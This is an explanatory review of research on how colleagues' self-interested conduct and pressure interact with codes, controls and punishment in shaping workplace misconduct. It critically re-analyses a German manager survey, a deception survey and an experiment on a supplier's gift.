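# How colleagues' conduct affects compliance with ethics and safety rules in organisations

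## Written rules, colleagues' habits and how they combine

Many companies have a code of conduct that forbids employees to accept gifts from suppliers, and in some of those companies nearly everyone accepts them. A new buyer at such a company reads the code in the first week, and in December sees colleagues take home wine from suppliers. The buyer now has conflicting evidence, from the code and from colleagues' behaviour, about what the company expects.

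Researchers in management, accounting and psychology have studied such conflicts since the 1980s. Few doubt that colleagues affect compliance, but they disagree about how well a code, a training course or a threat of dismissal works when colleagues put their own interests first. One view is that such colleagues make written rules ineffective, while another is that they are the reason a company needs written rules in the first place. The same question arises at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, where safety staff also work under published rules.

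### Ethical infrastructure

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Building Houses on Rocks*, a 2003 article by Ann Tenbrunsel, Kristin Smith-Crowe and Elizabeth Umphress. Their term "ethical infrastructure" covers the parts of an organisation that influence how ethically its members behave. *Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Work Climate* (Bellora-Bienengräber, Radtke and Widener, 2022) quotes the article's definitions of the two types of system that make up this infrastructure. Formal systems are the documented and standardised elements, such as codes, training courses, expense controls, reporting channels and scales of penalties. Informal systems are "indirect signals regarding appropriate ethical conduct", which people pick up from colleagues and superiors.

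Formal and informal systems each include communication, surveillance and sanctions. In the purchasing department, the code and the course that explains it are formal communication, while a remark over lunch that nobody bothers with the gift register is informal. Auditors carry out formal surveillance when they check the register, and colleagues carry out informal surveillance when they notice who receives gifts. A formal sanction is a warning letter or a dismissal. Informally, colleagues may shun a buyer who accepts too much or, in a department where accepting gifts is normal, a buyer who returns them. *Subjective Well-Being in Organizations* adds rewards for good conduct to these components, and treats ethical infrastructure as broader than an ethics programme because it includes the informal components.

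The management scholar Linda Treviño gives longer lists on the website of the research group Ethical Systems. Her formal systems include hiring, performance management and the authority structure, and her informal ones include role models, rituals and the stories people tell. She considers alignment between these systems most important. An organisation whose systems all favour good conduct will tend to get it, while one whose systems all favour misconduct sends an equally clear message. Mixed messages, like those the new buyer receives, also make misconduct more likely.

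Both systems operate within the organisation's climate, which Koetz and Hudson (2025) describe in *The Influence of Formal and Informal Ethical Systems on Employees’ Unethical Decisions* as its members' shared perceptions and expectations about appropriate behaviour. Psychologists measure climate by questionnaire. According to van Steenbergen and Ellemers in *The Social and Organizational Psychology of Compliance*, the most widely used one yields three dimensions, which measure how far people see decisions as guided by self-interest (instrumental), concern for others (caring), and respect for rules and professional standards (principled). Most of the research they review links instrumental climates to more lying, theft and bribe-taking, and caring and principled climates to less.

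Tenbrunsel, Smith-Crowe and Umphress picture formal systems as lying inside informal ones, with the organisation's climate around both, so they expect informal systems to have more influence. Employees judge a code by what Koetz and Hudson, summarising the 2003 article, call the "real rules": how coworkers behave, who wins promotion and whether anyone enforces the policy. Employees encounter the code perhaps once a year and in general terms, but they see colleagues' habits every day, in the situations they face themselves. Those habits also help them judge whether the company means what it wrote. People also want their group to accept them, so they adjust to what the group seems to think right.

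The expectation does not hold everywhere. Einarsen, in *Ethical Infrastructure and Successful Handling of Workplace Bullying*, surveyed personnel managers and elected safety representatives in Norwegian municipal organisations, 216 of which responded. The infrastructure as a whole accounted for 39.4 per cent of the variation in how successfully respondents thought their organisation handled bullying, but only formal sanctions made a significant contribution of their own. However, personnel managers help to run the formal procedures, and respondents were judging how cases were handled. Colleagues may have more influence on how much bullying occurs in the first place.

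A bolder claim is that a weak infrastructure can do more harm than none. The nearest experimental support covers only part of an infrastructure. Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999), in *Sanctioning systems, decision frames, and cooperation*, studied dilemmas in which each person gains by not cooperating, although the group does better if everyone cooperates. In two studies, a weak sanctioning system led to less cooperation than no sanctioning system. Sanctions also prompted people to see a business decision where they might have seen an ethical one. People who see a business decision consider what they would lose by not cooperating, which is little under a weak sanction, rather than whether it would be wrong. A third study supported the idea that this framing also determines whether people take the strength of the sanction into account.

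That is good evidence about penalties, but it doesn't settle whether the claim holds for an infrastructure that also has a code, training and long-standing colleagues. Van Steenbergen and Ellemers cite research suggesting that sanctions can also backfire because people feel distrusted when penalties are presented as a deterrent, and become less willing to follow the rules. Companies can end up with weak sanctions through decoupling, which means adopting a formal programme without carrying it out in daily work.

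### How colleagues influence conduct

A peer is a colleague at a similar level in the same organisation. Managers set examples too, but they hold formal power over pay and promotion, so researchers often study their influence separately.

Colleagues influence each other most simply by showing what is normal. A new buyer with no view on accepting Christmas wine from suppliers may decide it is acceptable after seeing ten colleagues take it, even if nobody defends the practice or mentions it. Van Steenbergen and Ellemers describe how people work out acceptable conduct from the behaviour they observe and from the choices that seem to bring rewards.

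Peers also show what goes unpunished. A code may threaten dismissal, but the buyer does not know first-hand how often the company dismisses anyone, and a colleague who has kept the wine for six years without trouble provides some evidence. Such conduct weakens the formal system by lowering the penalty that an observer expects. Colleagues can also lower the actual risk of punishment by staying silent. Research by the management scholar Timothy Kundro, described in UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Your high performance culture could be creating cheaters*, found that people are sometimes lenient towards those who conceal even severe violations. Kweku Adoboli, a trader at the Swiss bank UBS, went to prison for fraud. One colleague said that everybody knew Adoboli could make a mistake disappear and preferred not to know how. Van Steenbergen and Ellemers use the case to argue that investigators who look only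 for one culprit miss the behaviour of the people around that person.

Colleagues also influence conduct through approval and exclusion. People who follow the group's norms gain inclusion and respect at work, and over time they may come to see those norms as part of being a good professional. Norms adopted in this way have the most lasting influence because they no longer depend on anyone watching. They can support a code as easily as undermine it. In a department that returns every gift, for example, a buyer who keeps one risks colleagues' contempt well before any audit.

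What people do can differ from what they approve of. Social psychologists call the first a descriptive norm and the second an injunctive norm. Suppose that eight of ten buyers accept the wine, but six of the ten privately think it wrong. The newcomer sees eight people accepting and is likely to infer that all eight approve. If the six spoke up, the practice might end without any change to the code. A survey would need to ask both how colleagues behave and what they approve of to reveal this gap.

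### A formula for the combination

Colleagues can thus add to misconduct directly, and they can also change how well formal systems work. A simple equation keeps the two apart:

misconduct = a + bF + cP + dFP

F is the strength of formal systems. P is the self-focused behaviour of peers, meaning conduct that puts their own benefit ahead of the organisation's or other people's. a is the level of misconduct when F and P are both zero. b is the effect of formal systems when peers are not self-focused at all, and c is the effect of self-focused peers when there are no formal systems. The last term, the interaction, is how much the effect of a formal system depends on how peers behave.

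The two terms containing F add up to F × (b + dP), so each extra point of F changes misconduct by b + dP. If formal systems reduce misconduct at all among well-behaved peers, b is negative. If d is positive, b + dP then moves towards zero as P rises, so self-focused peers weaken formal systems. If d is negative, b + dP falls further below zero as P rises, so formal systems reduce misconduct more where peers are self-focused.

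Suppose that in an invented company F and P run from 0 to 10, misconduct is the number of incidents per hundred employees in a year, a = 20 and c = 2. With a positive interaction (b = −1 and d = 0.1), raising F by one point prevents 0.8 incidents when P is 2 but only 0.2 when P is 8. With a negative interaction (b = −0.1 and d = −0.1), the same increase prevents 0.3 incidents when P is 2 and 0.9 when P is 8.

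| Interaction | Peers | Incidents at F = 0 | Incidents at F = 10 | Incidents prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.1 | P = 2 | 24 | 16 | 8 |
| d = 0.1 | P = 8 | 36 | 34 | 2 |
| d = −0.1 | P = 2 | 24 | 21 | 3 |
| d = −0.1 | P = 8 | 36 | 27 | 9 |

A company full of self-focused staff has the most to gain from codes and controls if d is negative. If d is positive, it would waste most of the money it spends on them unless it dealt with the staff first.

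There are plausible arguments for either sign of d. Bellora-Bienengräber and colleagues expected it to be positive, because a manager who notices that peers contradict the official message will respond less to it. Koetz and Hudson expected it to be negative. They reasoned that rules add little where peers behave well, because people follow their peers, but that employees turn to the rules where peers behave badly, provided the rules are clear and carry real penalties. In a survey of 974 employees that Tenbrunsel and colleagues published in 2014 (summarised in Ethical Systems' *The Ethics “Fix”*), formal systems predicted less deception only under strong informal pressure to break the rules, which fits a negative d.

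Any estimate of d needs caution, because d can be negative even when a formal system prevents the same proportion of incidents among better and worse peers. For example, a system that prevents a quarter of all incidents would cut 24 incidents to 18 among the better peers and 36 to 27 among the worse ones. It prevents more incidents among the worse peers, so d is negative. The equation also treats the effect of strengthening a formal system as linear. If weak sanctions are worse than none and strong sanctions are better, a single b will misdescribe that effect.

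Studies also define "misconduct" differently. Bellora-Bienengräber and colleagues measured counterproductive work behaviour, which violates an organisation's own norms and harms the organisation or its members. They see considerable overlap between this and unethical behaviour, which violates the norms of society. Evans, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *The individual and situational factors predicting unethical behaviour in the workplace*, argue that the overlap is small and that researchers should not treat the two as interchangeable. Two studies may therefore find different values of d partly because they counted different acts.

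### Why cause is hard to establish

A researcher might find that buyers who accept gifts mostly work beside other buyers who accept gifts. This could be a peer effect, in which people change their conduct because of how their peers behave. Selection, the sorting of similar people into the same workplace, would explain the pattern equally well. It happens when a department hires people like its existing staff, or when scrupulous people see how the department works and soon leave. The buyers would then resemble each other even if none had influenced another.

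Shared surroundings produce the same pattern. Van Steenbergen and Ellemers describe how employees at the American bank Wells Fargo, facing impossible sales targets and the threat of losing their jobs, opened accounts without customers' consent. Some may have copied colleagues, but the targets alone could have driven each of them to do it. The effect of formal systems is similarly hard to judge. Companies often tighten controls after a scandal, so a survey the following year may find the strictest rules where conduct has been worst.

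Many studies also rely on self-reports, in which the same person describes the company's rules, their colleagues' behaviour and their own misconduct. People who cheat have a motive to believe that everyone does, and resentful employees may rate both the rules and their colleagues poorly. Either bias can make the answers correlate even if colleagues don't influence one another.

Experiments remove selection by assigning peers' conduct at random. In 1996 Jones and Kavanagh asked students to imagine a job in which they could inflate their expense claims, and varied whether the peers and the manager in the story behaved ethically. The correlation between peers' conduct and the intention to cheat was about 0.25 among 138 undergraduates. Among 154 business students it was 0.12, which was not statistically significant. Evans and colleagues repeated the experiments with 2,218 participants. The influence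 of the situation was in the same direction as in 1996, but its size varied considerably. Random assignment made these experiments less realistic, because participants stated their intentions in an imagined company and faced no consequences. The team also followed 1,747 people's reports of their own unethical behaviour at work. These reports concern real conduct but have the weaknesses of self-report.

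Part of the trouble is that many studies use "ethical culture" to cover matters that F and P keep separate. In *Rethinking Organizational Ethical Culture*, Ross and Arnold (2026) analysed 155 articles and found the term poorly defined. In 41 per cent of the definitions, ethical culture was whatever part of a culture results in ethical behaviour, so researchers using them could never find that ethical culture fails to produce ethical behaviour. Some questionnaires are also circular, because they measure the culture partly by asking whether coworkers behave unethically, and researchers then use the score to predict unethical behaviour. Ross and Arnold also found that 87 per cent of the quantitative articles that claimed to study whole organisations had analysed only individual employees' perceptions. Two people in one department can perceive it quite differently, so a correlation across such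 perceptions may reflect the respondents more than their workplaces.

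## Two surveys that disagree about self-interested peers

Two workplace surveys point to opposite signs for d, the interaction term in the equation for misconduct. Bellora-Bienengräber and colleagues surveyed 120 German department managers and found some evidence that d is positive, meaning that formal systems do less good where peers are self-focused. A survey of 974 employees by Kristin Smith-Crowe, Ann Tenbrunsel and colleagues points to a negative d, meaning that formal systems do more good where peers are self-focused.

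### Ethical controls in 120 German firms

Bellora-Bienengräber and colleagues randomly selected 998 firms from a database of 8,632 German firms with at least 250 employees and approached one manager in each. Of the 152 who answered, 32 had no peers at their own level, which left 120 managers. On average, they had been managers for 11 years and supervised about 18 people. The team chose department managers because senior managers design a firm's controls and can report only what they intended, while a department manager can report how the controls appear to someone subject to them.

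The formal system in this survey is the firm's management control system, the practices that steer its members towards its goals. In 1995 the management scholar Robert Simons divided such systems into four "levers", and the survey measured how much ethical content managers saw in each. The researchers illustrate the levers with a scandal at Temple University, where the director of an online MBA programme tried to raise its place in a magazine's rankings by overstating how many new students had submitted admission-test scores.

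- Beliefs control is the formal communication of an organisation's values. Temple could have told its staff to approach all matters with integrity and honesty.
- Boundary control marks out forbidden conduct. Temple could have stressed that misreporting was off limits.
- Diagnostic control compares results with targets. Temple could have rewarded a better ranking only if staff had achieved it honestly.
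- Interactive control is the discussion of strategy between superiors and their staff. Temple could have pursued new opportunities only where they were compatible with its values.

Managers rated statements about each lever on a scale from 1 to 7. For beliefs control, one statement was that the mission statement clearly communicates the firm's ethical values. For diagnostic control, they rated how much ethical conduct mattered when their superior tracked their progress towards targets. The team averaged the four levers, with equal weights, into one score. F in the equation is therefore one manager's impression of the controls. Some statements were also about whether the controls work, for example that the mission statement inspires people to behave ethically.

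The team measured peers' self-focused behaviour with five statements about managers at the respondent's own level, such as that they "are mostly out for themselves". The average answer was about 3.1 out of 7, which leans towards disagreement. None of the statements mentions breaking rules. The peers ran other departments, so respondents may have seen little of their daily work.

The outcome was counterproductive work behaviour. Managers reported how often in the past year they had missed appointments without notice, complained about insignificant things and failed to care about using the firm's resources efficiently. The team had also asked about feigning sickness and running down the firm to outsiders, but dropped both questions because the answers varied too little or bunched too tightly. The average across the remaining three behaviours was 2.04 on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always),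 and no manager averaged more than 4. These behaviours are much less serious than bribery or fraud.

### How much peers changed the effect of controls

The main results are standardised coefficients, which measure how many standard deviations misconduct changes when another variable rises by one standard deviation. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average.) Managers who saw more ethical content in their firm's controls reported less misconduct (coefficient −0.219, p = 0.008). The coefficient for self-focused peers was 0.103 (p = 0.127), which is too uncertain to show a direct effect. The interaction between ethical controls and self-focused peers was 0.118 (p = 0.096).

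Bellora-Bienengräber and colleagues also estimated the effect of controls when peers' self-focus was one standard deviation below average, at the average and one above. The second and third columns of the table give these estimates, apparently in the scales' original units. The last two columns give the expected misconduct score when ethical controls are weak (one standard deviation below average) or strong (one above), calculated approximately from the published coefficients.

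| Peers' self-focus | Effect of one point more on controls | 95% confidence interval | Misconduct, weak controls | Misconduct, strong controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.258 | −0.471 to −0.044 | 2.20 | 1.78 |
| Average | −0.174 | −0.320 to −0.027 | 2.20 | 1.91 |
| High | −0.090 | −0.265 to 0.085 | 2.20 | 2.05 |

In the equation, b is −0.174 and d is 0.084, with P measured from its average. Controls help about a third as much among highly self-focused peers as among the least self-focused. If the linear trend continued, the benefit would fall to zero about two standard deviations above the average, where a manager would rate peers' self-focus at roughly 6 out of 7. "High" in the table means a rating of only about 4.6, just above the midpoint of the scale.

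All these differences are small. Among the least self-focused peers, moving from weak to strong controls lowers the misconduct score by 0.42. Because the score averages three questions, this drop equals a little more than one step on one question, such as complaining slightly less often. Among highly self-focused peers, the drop is less than half a step on one question.

Expected misconduct is higher when peers are self-focused, but only if controls are strong. Under weak controls, it is the same whatever the peers are like. If managers simply copied their peers, they should do so at least as much when the firm offers little guidance. The finding fits better with the idea that peers contradict an official message, which they can do only if the firm has one.

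### Uncertainty about the interaction

The p-value of 0.096 comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only results in the predicted direction. Such a test can be reasonable when nobody expects the opposite result, but here the direction is in dispute. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.19, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the interaction runs from roughly −0.06 to 0.30. The data are therefore compatible with a sizeable positive interaction, no interaction or a slightly negative one.

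The interaction tests whether the effect of controls differs with peers' self-focus. In the table, controls have a statistically significant effect at low and average levels of self-focus but not at the high level. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, so this pattern isn't enough to conclude that controls stop working among selfish peers.

Bellora-Bienengräber and colleagues draw more confidence from a model that also accounts for the firm's structure, its incentives and the manager's personality, in which the interaction rises to 0.151 (one-tailed p < 0.05). Judging from its fit statistics, however, this model estimates about 80 quantities from 120 managers. The team chose not to put all four levers and their interactions into one model because it would have had to estimate 41 quantities, with fewer than three managers for each, and they wanted at least ten. By that standard, the model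 with about 80 quantities deserves little weight.

Another model reversed the order of events, so that a self-focused department came first and influenced the controls and the peers. The interaction was then 0.094 and not significant. The estimate was positive in every published version, but all the versions use the same 120 people, so they are not independent confirmations.

When the team tested the levers one at a time, the interaction appeared only for beliefs control. Boundary and interactive controls still predicted less misconduct, but without a detectable interaction, and diagnostic control did not predict misconduct. Any evidence here that self-focused peers weaken a formal system therefore mostly concerns mission statements and senior managers' talk about values. There is little evidence here on whether peers also weaken a code that forbids particular acts.

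### Punishment and the manager's own department

The team measured the threat of punishment for violating ethical values separately from the four levers. A greater threat was associated with more misconduct. The coefficients were 0.185 and 0.167 in the two models that included it, both significant only at the 10 per cent level. Firms may threaten punishment because misconduct is already common. Threats may also provoke resentment, and the team notes that managers sometimes resist controls they experience as coercive.

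Punishment is also hard to separate from the rest of the formal system in these data. Managers who saw more ethical content in their controls also reported a stronger threat of punishment (a correlation of about 0.45). Adding punishment and measures of incentives to the model together changed the coefficient for ethical controls from −0.198 to −0.309. A firm can't easily have the ethical controls without some of the punishment, so the second figure may overstate what it would gain by strengthening its whole system.

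Managers' misconduct also predicted a more self-focused department, with a coefficient of 0.154 (p = 0.033). Bellora-Bienengräber and colleagues attribute this to social learning, in which employees watch their manager to find out what the firm rewards. They suggest that ethical controls can therefore improve departments by improving managers' conduct. But in their main model, stronger ethical controls also directly predicted a more self-focused department, with a coefficient of 0.203. The indirect effect through managers' conduct was only −0.219 × 0.154, or about −0.03. Overall, managers who reported stronger ethical controls did not report less self-focused departments (correlation 0.08, not significant).

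### One manager's view of each firm

Only 12 per cent of the managers approached gave usable answers. Participating firms were similar to the others in the sample in size and profitability, and early and late respondents gave similar answers, but neither comparison tests whether the managers who ignored the questionnaire behaved worse. Managers who miss appointments may also be less likely to finish a survey on employee behaviour, and their absence would make any effect on misconduct harder to detect.

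Human resources managers made up 42.5 per cent of the respondents. Like the personnel managers in Einarsen's survey on bullying, they often help to run the formal system they were rating. The team added a variable for working in human resources, and it predicted none of the main measures, so these managers probably did not rate the controls much more generously than others did. The interaction could still differ for them, because a human resources manager may know the code in detail and pay less attention than a sales manager to what peers think of it.

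The survey also has the usual weaknesses of self-report, because one person in each firm supplied all the information. Managers who scored high on distrust of others were much more likely to call their peers self-focused, with a correlation of 0.471. Some may have learned distrust from selfish colleagues, but others may see selfishness wherever they work. The same problem affects the link between self-focused peers and a self-focused department, since managers rated both using nearly identical statements.

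As precautions, the researchers promised anonymity, gave the survey a neutral title and separated related questions. They also checked whether respondents' wish to look good could explain the results, and it made little difference. A general tendency to answer harshly would raise simple correlations more readily than it would create an interaction. But no adjustment can replace another person's account of how the manager or the peers behave.

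### Deception under pressure to do wrong

Smith-Crowe and colleagues studied how formal systems that direct employees towards ethical acts interact with informal systems that direct them towards fraud. They measured deception, which they treat as a key component of fraud. Stronger formal systems were associated with less deception where the informal push to do wrong was strong, but made little difference where it was not.

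The data came from a national business ethics survey, according to *The Continued Need for Diversity in Fraud Research* (Anand, Dacin and Murphy, 2014), which introduced the journal issue that carried the study. It describes the outcome as deceiving others within the organisation. Ethical Systems gives ethics training and advice hotlines as examples of the formal systems. Neither these accounts nor the study's abstract includes coefficients or question wording, so it is unclear how large the interaction was, who exerted the pressure, and whether respondents reported their own deception or other people's.

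A sales team might expect a new member to backdate an order so that it counts towards this quarter's target. Training may have taught the newcomer that this is fraud, and a hotline lets them consult someone outside the team. Both give the newcomer a reason to refuse that does not depend on colleagues' approval. In a team where nobody backdates orders, the newcomer may never need either. Koetz and Hudson reason similarly about employees who turn to rules when peers behave badly, and their experiment showed an interaction in the same direction.

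Anand and colleagues see the result as important for weighing the costs and benefits of fraud prevention. Ethical Systems goes further, concluding that where informal systems already favour good conduct, formal ones are at best weak safeguards and at worst a waste of money. A comparison between employees cannot establish that. A company may have honest teams today partly because it trained people and dismissed offenders for years. If it stopped, the teams might stay honest for a while and then change as people left, and the survey would not have shown this risk.

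The two surveys also lead to different advice for a company with selfish staff. Bellora-Bienengräber and colleagues recommend hiring, training and keeping managers who are less self-focused, or making existing unselfish behaviour more visible, because ethical controls alone are not enough. The deception findings would give the same company unusually good reason to spend money on training and hotlines. It could do both, but with a limited budget it would need to know which result applied to its own problem.

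### Possible reasons for the opposite signs

The surveys have little in common beyond the question of how formal and informal systems combine.

| | Bellora-Bienengräber and colleagues | Smith-Crowe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 120 department managers, one per firm | 974 employees of for-profit organisations |
| Formal system | Ethical content of four control levers | Systems such as ethics training and advice hotlines |
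| Informal system | Self-focused behaviour of managers at the same level | Informal pressure to do wrong |
| Outcome | Three minor counterproductive behaviours | Deception |
| Interaction | Positive, with weak evidence | Negative |

The simplest explanation is that the German interaction arose by chance. If the true coefficient were 0.118, a survey of 120 managers would detect it only about 25 per cent of the time, using a two-tailed test at the 5 per cent level. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time would have required about 550 managers. A survey of 974 people with similarly precise measures would detect an interaction of that size about 96 per cent of the time. The precision of the deception survey's measures is unknown, but its larger sample is better suited to finding an interaction. A larger German survey with the same questions would test this explanation.

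The two surveys may also both be right, because selfishness and pressure are different things. Colleagues who are mostly self-interested may leave a newcomer alone, or even report a fraud to protect their own position. Pressure to do wrong means somebody wants the newcomer to take part. That pressure may come from a superior rather than a peer, in which case the deception survey is weaker evidence about peers than it first seems. Self-interested peers could make a mission statement less believable, while a hotline could help employees resist a demand for false figures. In that case, d would be positive for selfishness and negative for pressure.

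The theory behind the German prediction fits this distinction poorly. Bellora-Bienengräber and colleagues relied on groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for when members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop weighing alternatives realistically. Managers who run separate departments and put their own interests first don't sound much like a close-knit group. Groupthink seems more likely in a team that presses its members to join in a deception, yet formal systems appeared to help in that situation.

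The German data could help test whether pressure works differently from selfishness. The questionnaire measured pressure from financial incentives, which can tempt people to do wrong without pressing them to. This pressure was associated with more misconduct (a coefficient of 0.206 in the first model that included it). A further analysis could check whether ethical controls had a larger effect where this pressure was high. Such a negative interaction, alongside the positive one for self-focused peers, would greatly strengthen the case for treating selfishness and pressure separately.

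The two surveys also measured different kinds of misconduct. Ethics training can teach an employee to recognise fraud, but it can do little about a manager who grumbles or misses meetings. Deception may also be so rare without pressure that formal systems have almost nothing to reduce, which alone would produce a negative d. The German team did not measure deception, so their data cannot show whether the sign would reverse for more serious acts. They could, however, analyse their three behaviours separately. The three were only weakly correlated, and an interaction that came entirely from complaining would have little bearing on fraud.

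The type of formal system may also matter. Colleagues can discredit a mission statement by openly ignoring it, but a hotline run by another department still works even if colleagues are selfish. The results for individual levers offer some support, since the interaction was significant only for beliefs control. But the interaction may still be about the same size for the other levers. Showing a difference would require comparing the coefficients, and the paper gives no figures for the separate levers.

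Finally, d could appear positive or negative even if formal systems had no effect on conduct. If firms tighten their controls after misconduct mainly where managers are selfish, controls will look less effective among selfish peers than they are, which makes d appear positive. In the deception survey, if respondents were reporting their own acts, those who had deceived someone may have excused themselves by describing heavy pressure and poor training. Deception would then seem more common where pressure was strong and formal systems were weak, which makes d appear negative. To rule out both possibilities, researchers would have to set the rules and the peers' behaviour themselves.

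## Two experiments on codes, punishment and what colleagues do

Koetz and Hudson invented a company in which a manager receives a phone from a would-be supplier, so that they could control both the rules and the peers' behaviour. Tenbrunsel and Messick varied the penalties in an invented decision about pollution. Both pairs concluded that punishment can increase misconduct. Koetz and Hudson concluded that this happens when punishment is harsh but the rules are vague, and Tenbrunsel and Messick that it happens when punishment is weak. The evidence for Tenbrunsel and Messick's conclusion is better.

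### The supplier's phone

Koetz and Hudson recruited 374 US residents with management jobs through MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Everyone read about Alex, a newly hired technology manager who must choose among three suppliers with similar quotes. A few days before the decision, one supplier sends Alex an iPhone. Participants rated how likely Alex was to keep it, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely).

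The researchers randomly assigned participants to eight versions of the story, which differed in three ways:

- The clear code told employees to return every gift promptly and inform the company. The unclear code asked them only to be responsible, keep up good relationships with business partners and manage resources properly.
- Strong punishment meant possible dismissal or criminal proceedings. Weak punishment meant a verbal warning and training.
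- In 90 days at the company, Alex had seen either that all the other managers kept every gift and reported none (dishonest peers) or that they returned and reported every one (honest peers).

The table gives the mean rating for each version, with its standard error in brackets. A standard error measures how much a mean would typically vary if the researchers repeated the study with new participants.

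| Code and punishment | Honest peers | Dishonest peers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear code, weak punishment | 2.22 (0.21) | 5.18 (0.22) | 2.96 |
| Unclear code, strong punishment | 1.75 (0.22) | 5.59 (0.20) | 3.84 |
| Clear code, weak punishment | 1.83 (0.19) | 5.00 (0.20) | 3.17 |
| Clear code, strong punishment | 1.93 (0.23) | 4.27 (0.25) | 2.34 |

Peers had by far the largest effect. On average, dishonest peers raised the rating by 3.08 points, while a clear code lowered it by 0.43. Strong punishment lowered it by 0.17, but this effect was not statistically significant.

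The story contrasted two extremes of peer behaviour, and participants rated the dishonest peers' conduct 2.68 points more unethical than the honest peers' on a seven-point scale. They rated the clear code only 0.50 points clearer and stricter than the unclear one, and the strong punishment only 0.62 points stronger than the weak one. Because the contrast between peers was so much larger, the experiment's results don't show that peers matter seven times as much as codes in an ordinary company, where some colleagues take gifts and others don't.

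The next table shows the effect of each change to the formal system, with approximate 95 per cent margins of error calculated from the standard errors.

| Change | Honest peers | Dishonest peers |
|---|---|---|
| Clear code instead of unclear, under weak punishment | −0.39 ± 0.55 | −0.18 ± 0.58 |
| Clear code instead of unclear, under strong punishment | +0.18 ± 0.62 | −1.32 ± 0.63 |
| Strong punishment instead of weak, with unclear code | −0.47 ± 0.60 | +0.41 ± 0.58 |
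| Strong punishment instead of weak, with clear code | +0.10 ± 0.58 | −0.73 ± 0.63 |
| Clear code and strong punishment instead of neither | −0.29 ± 0.61 | −0.91 ± 0.65 |

When peers were dishonest, a clear code and strong punishment together lowered the rating by almost a point. A clear code with weak punishment had no detectable effect, although a modest benefit is within the margin of error.

In the equation for misconduct, let F be 1 for a clear code with strong punishment and 0 for neither, and let P be 1 for dishonest peers and 0 for honest ones. Then a = 2.22, b = −0.29, c = 2.96 and d = −0.62. The negative d means that the formal system reduced misconduct more among dishonest peers, as Koetz and Hudson expected, but its margin of error is about 0.89, so the true value could be zero or slightly positive.

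The evidence for a negative d is stronger for the code on its own. Averaged over the two levels of punishment, a clear code lowered the rating by 0.75 among dishonest peers and by only about 0.1 among honest ones (p = 0.036 for the difference). All of this difference came from the versions with strong punishment, since a clear code backed only by a warning had no larger effect among dishonest peers than among honest ones.

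### Little misconduct left to reduce

When peers were honest, no change to the code or the punishment had a statistically significant effect. Koetz and Hudson say this supports their prediction that formal systems make no difference where peers behave well. But the average rating among honest peers was 1.93 on a scale that starts at 1, so even a perfect formal system could have lowered it by only 0.93 points, a limitation known as a floor effect.

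The sign of d depends partly on how close the ratings already were to the minimum. For people with honest peers, the rating was 1.22 points above the minimum, and a clear code and strong punishment together lowered it by 0.29 points, or 24 per cent of that gap. For people with dishonest peers, they lowered it by 0.91 of 4.18 points, or 22 per cent. The formal system had about the same proportional effect in both groups, so the negative d does not mean that people with honest colleagues ignore the rules.

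A seven-point scale also hides changes in the likelihood of rare events. A participant who thinks there is one chance in 50 that Alex keeps the phone would probably answer 1, as would one who thinks there is one chance in 5,000. The difference hardly matters for a phone, but a reduction of that size in the chance of a falsified safety inspection could justify the whole cost of a formal system, and this experiment would not detect it. Koetz and Hudson themselves suggest that rules may matter more, and peers less, for an act as harmful as negligence in a hospital.

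### Harsh punishment under a vague code

When peers were dishonest and the code was unclear, the mean rating rose from 5.18 under weak punishment to 5.59 under strong punishment. Koetz and Hudson conclude that punishment is counterproductive without clear rules. However, this 0.41-point rise is only about 1.4 times its standard error, which is about 0.30 (the square root of 0.22² + 0.20²). If punishment had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large, in either direction, about one time in six. To detect a true rise of 0.41 reliably, the researchers would have needed about 200 people for each version, roughly four times as many as they had.

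Their statistical support comes from another comparison, of how much dishonest peers raised the rating under each combination of code and punishment (the last column of the first table). With an unclear code, the increase was 3.84 under strong punishment and 2.96 under weak punishment, a gap of 0.88. More than half of this gap comes from the participants who read about honest peers, among whom strong punishment lowered the rating from 2.22 to 1.75. A threat that deters people with honest colleagues widens the difference between honest and dishonest workplaces without making anyone behave worse.

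The paper also greatly overstates the certainty of such gaps. It gives t-values (differences divided by their standard errors) of 78 for the gap with an unclear code and 118, ignoring the sign, for the gap with a clear one. For the clear code, the paper's figures imply a standard error of about 0.29 for the influence of peers under each level of punishment, but only 0.007 for the difference between the two. The two estimates came from separate groups of participants, so the standard error of the difference should be larger than that of either estimate, but it is about 40 times smaller. The standard errors in the table of means imply t-values of about 2.1 for the unclear code and 1.9 for the clear one.

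The main analysis does not have this problem. Its three-way interaction was significant (p = 0.005), meaning that the combined effect of code and punishment depends on how peers behave. Calculating the interaction from the standard errors of the eight means gives almost exactly the same result. Among dishonest peers, strong punishment lowered the rating by 0.73 with a clear code and raised it by 0.41 with an unclear one. The difference between these effects, 1.14 points, is about 2.6 times its standard error. This is good evidence that punishment works better with a clear code when peers are dishonest. It is still uncertain whether strong punishment does harm or has no effect when the code is unclear.

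The vague code never mentions gifts, so a threat to dismiss anyone who breaks the rules doesn't obviously apply to Alex, and it would not be surprising if the threat had no effect. Koetz and Hudson explain its apparent harm by reactance, the urge to resist a threat to one's freedom. But a clear ban on gifts with a threat of dismissal restricts Alex more than a vague code does, so it should provoke more reactance, and yet strong punishment lowered the rating in that case.

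### How people work out the real rules

Before the experiment, Koetz and Hudson had 275 MTurk workers of various nationalities read the same stories. The workers explained in writing why Alex would keep or return the phone, and why they themselves would keep or return it.

Many participants inferred the rules from what their peers did. When all the other managers kept gifts, some decided that the code was "purely for show", even if it banned gifts outright. Where the code was vague, one participant reasoned that senior managers had been there for years and would know whether gifts were allowed. Because nobody seemed to have been punished for keeping a gift, participants also thought the company was unlikely to act, however severe its stated penalties. Others thought that a manager who returned the phone might look self-righteous or lose allies, which would be hard on a newcomer.

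Honest peers had the opposite effect. Participants took the returned gifts as evidence that the company enforced its rules, and some assumed that it had banned gifts even though the code did not cover them. Even with dishonest peers and a vague code, 25 of the reasons participants gave for refusing cited rules or company policy. They may have brought these expectations from their own workplaces, in which case a vague code in an experiment is not the same as having no rule.

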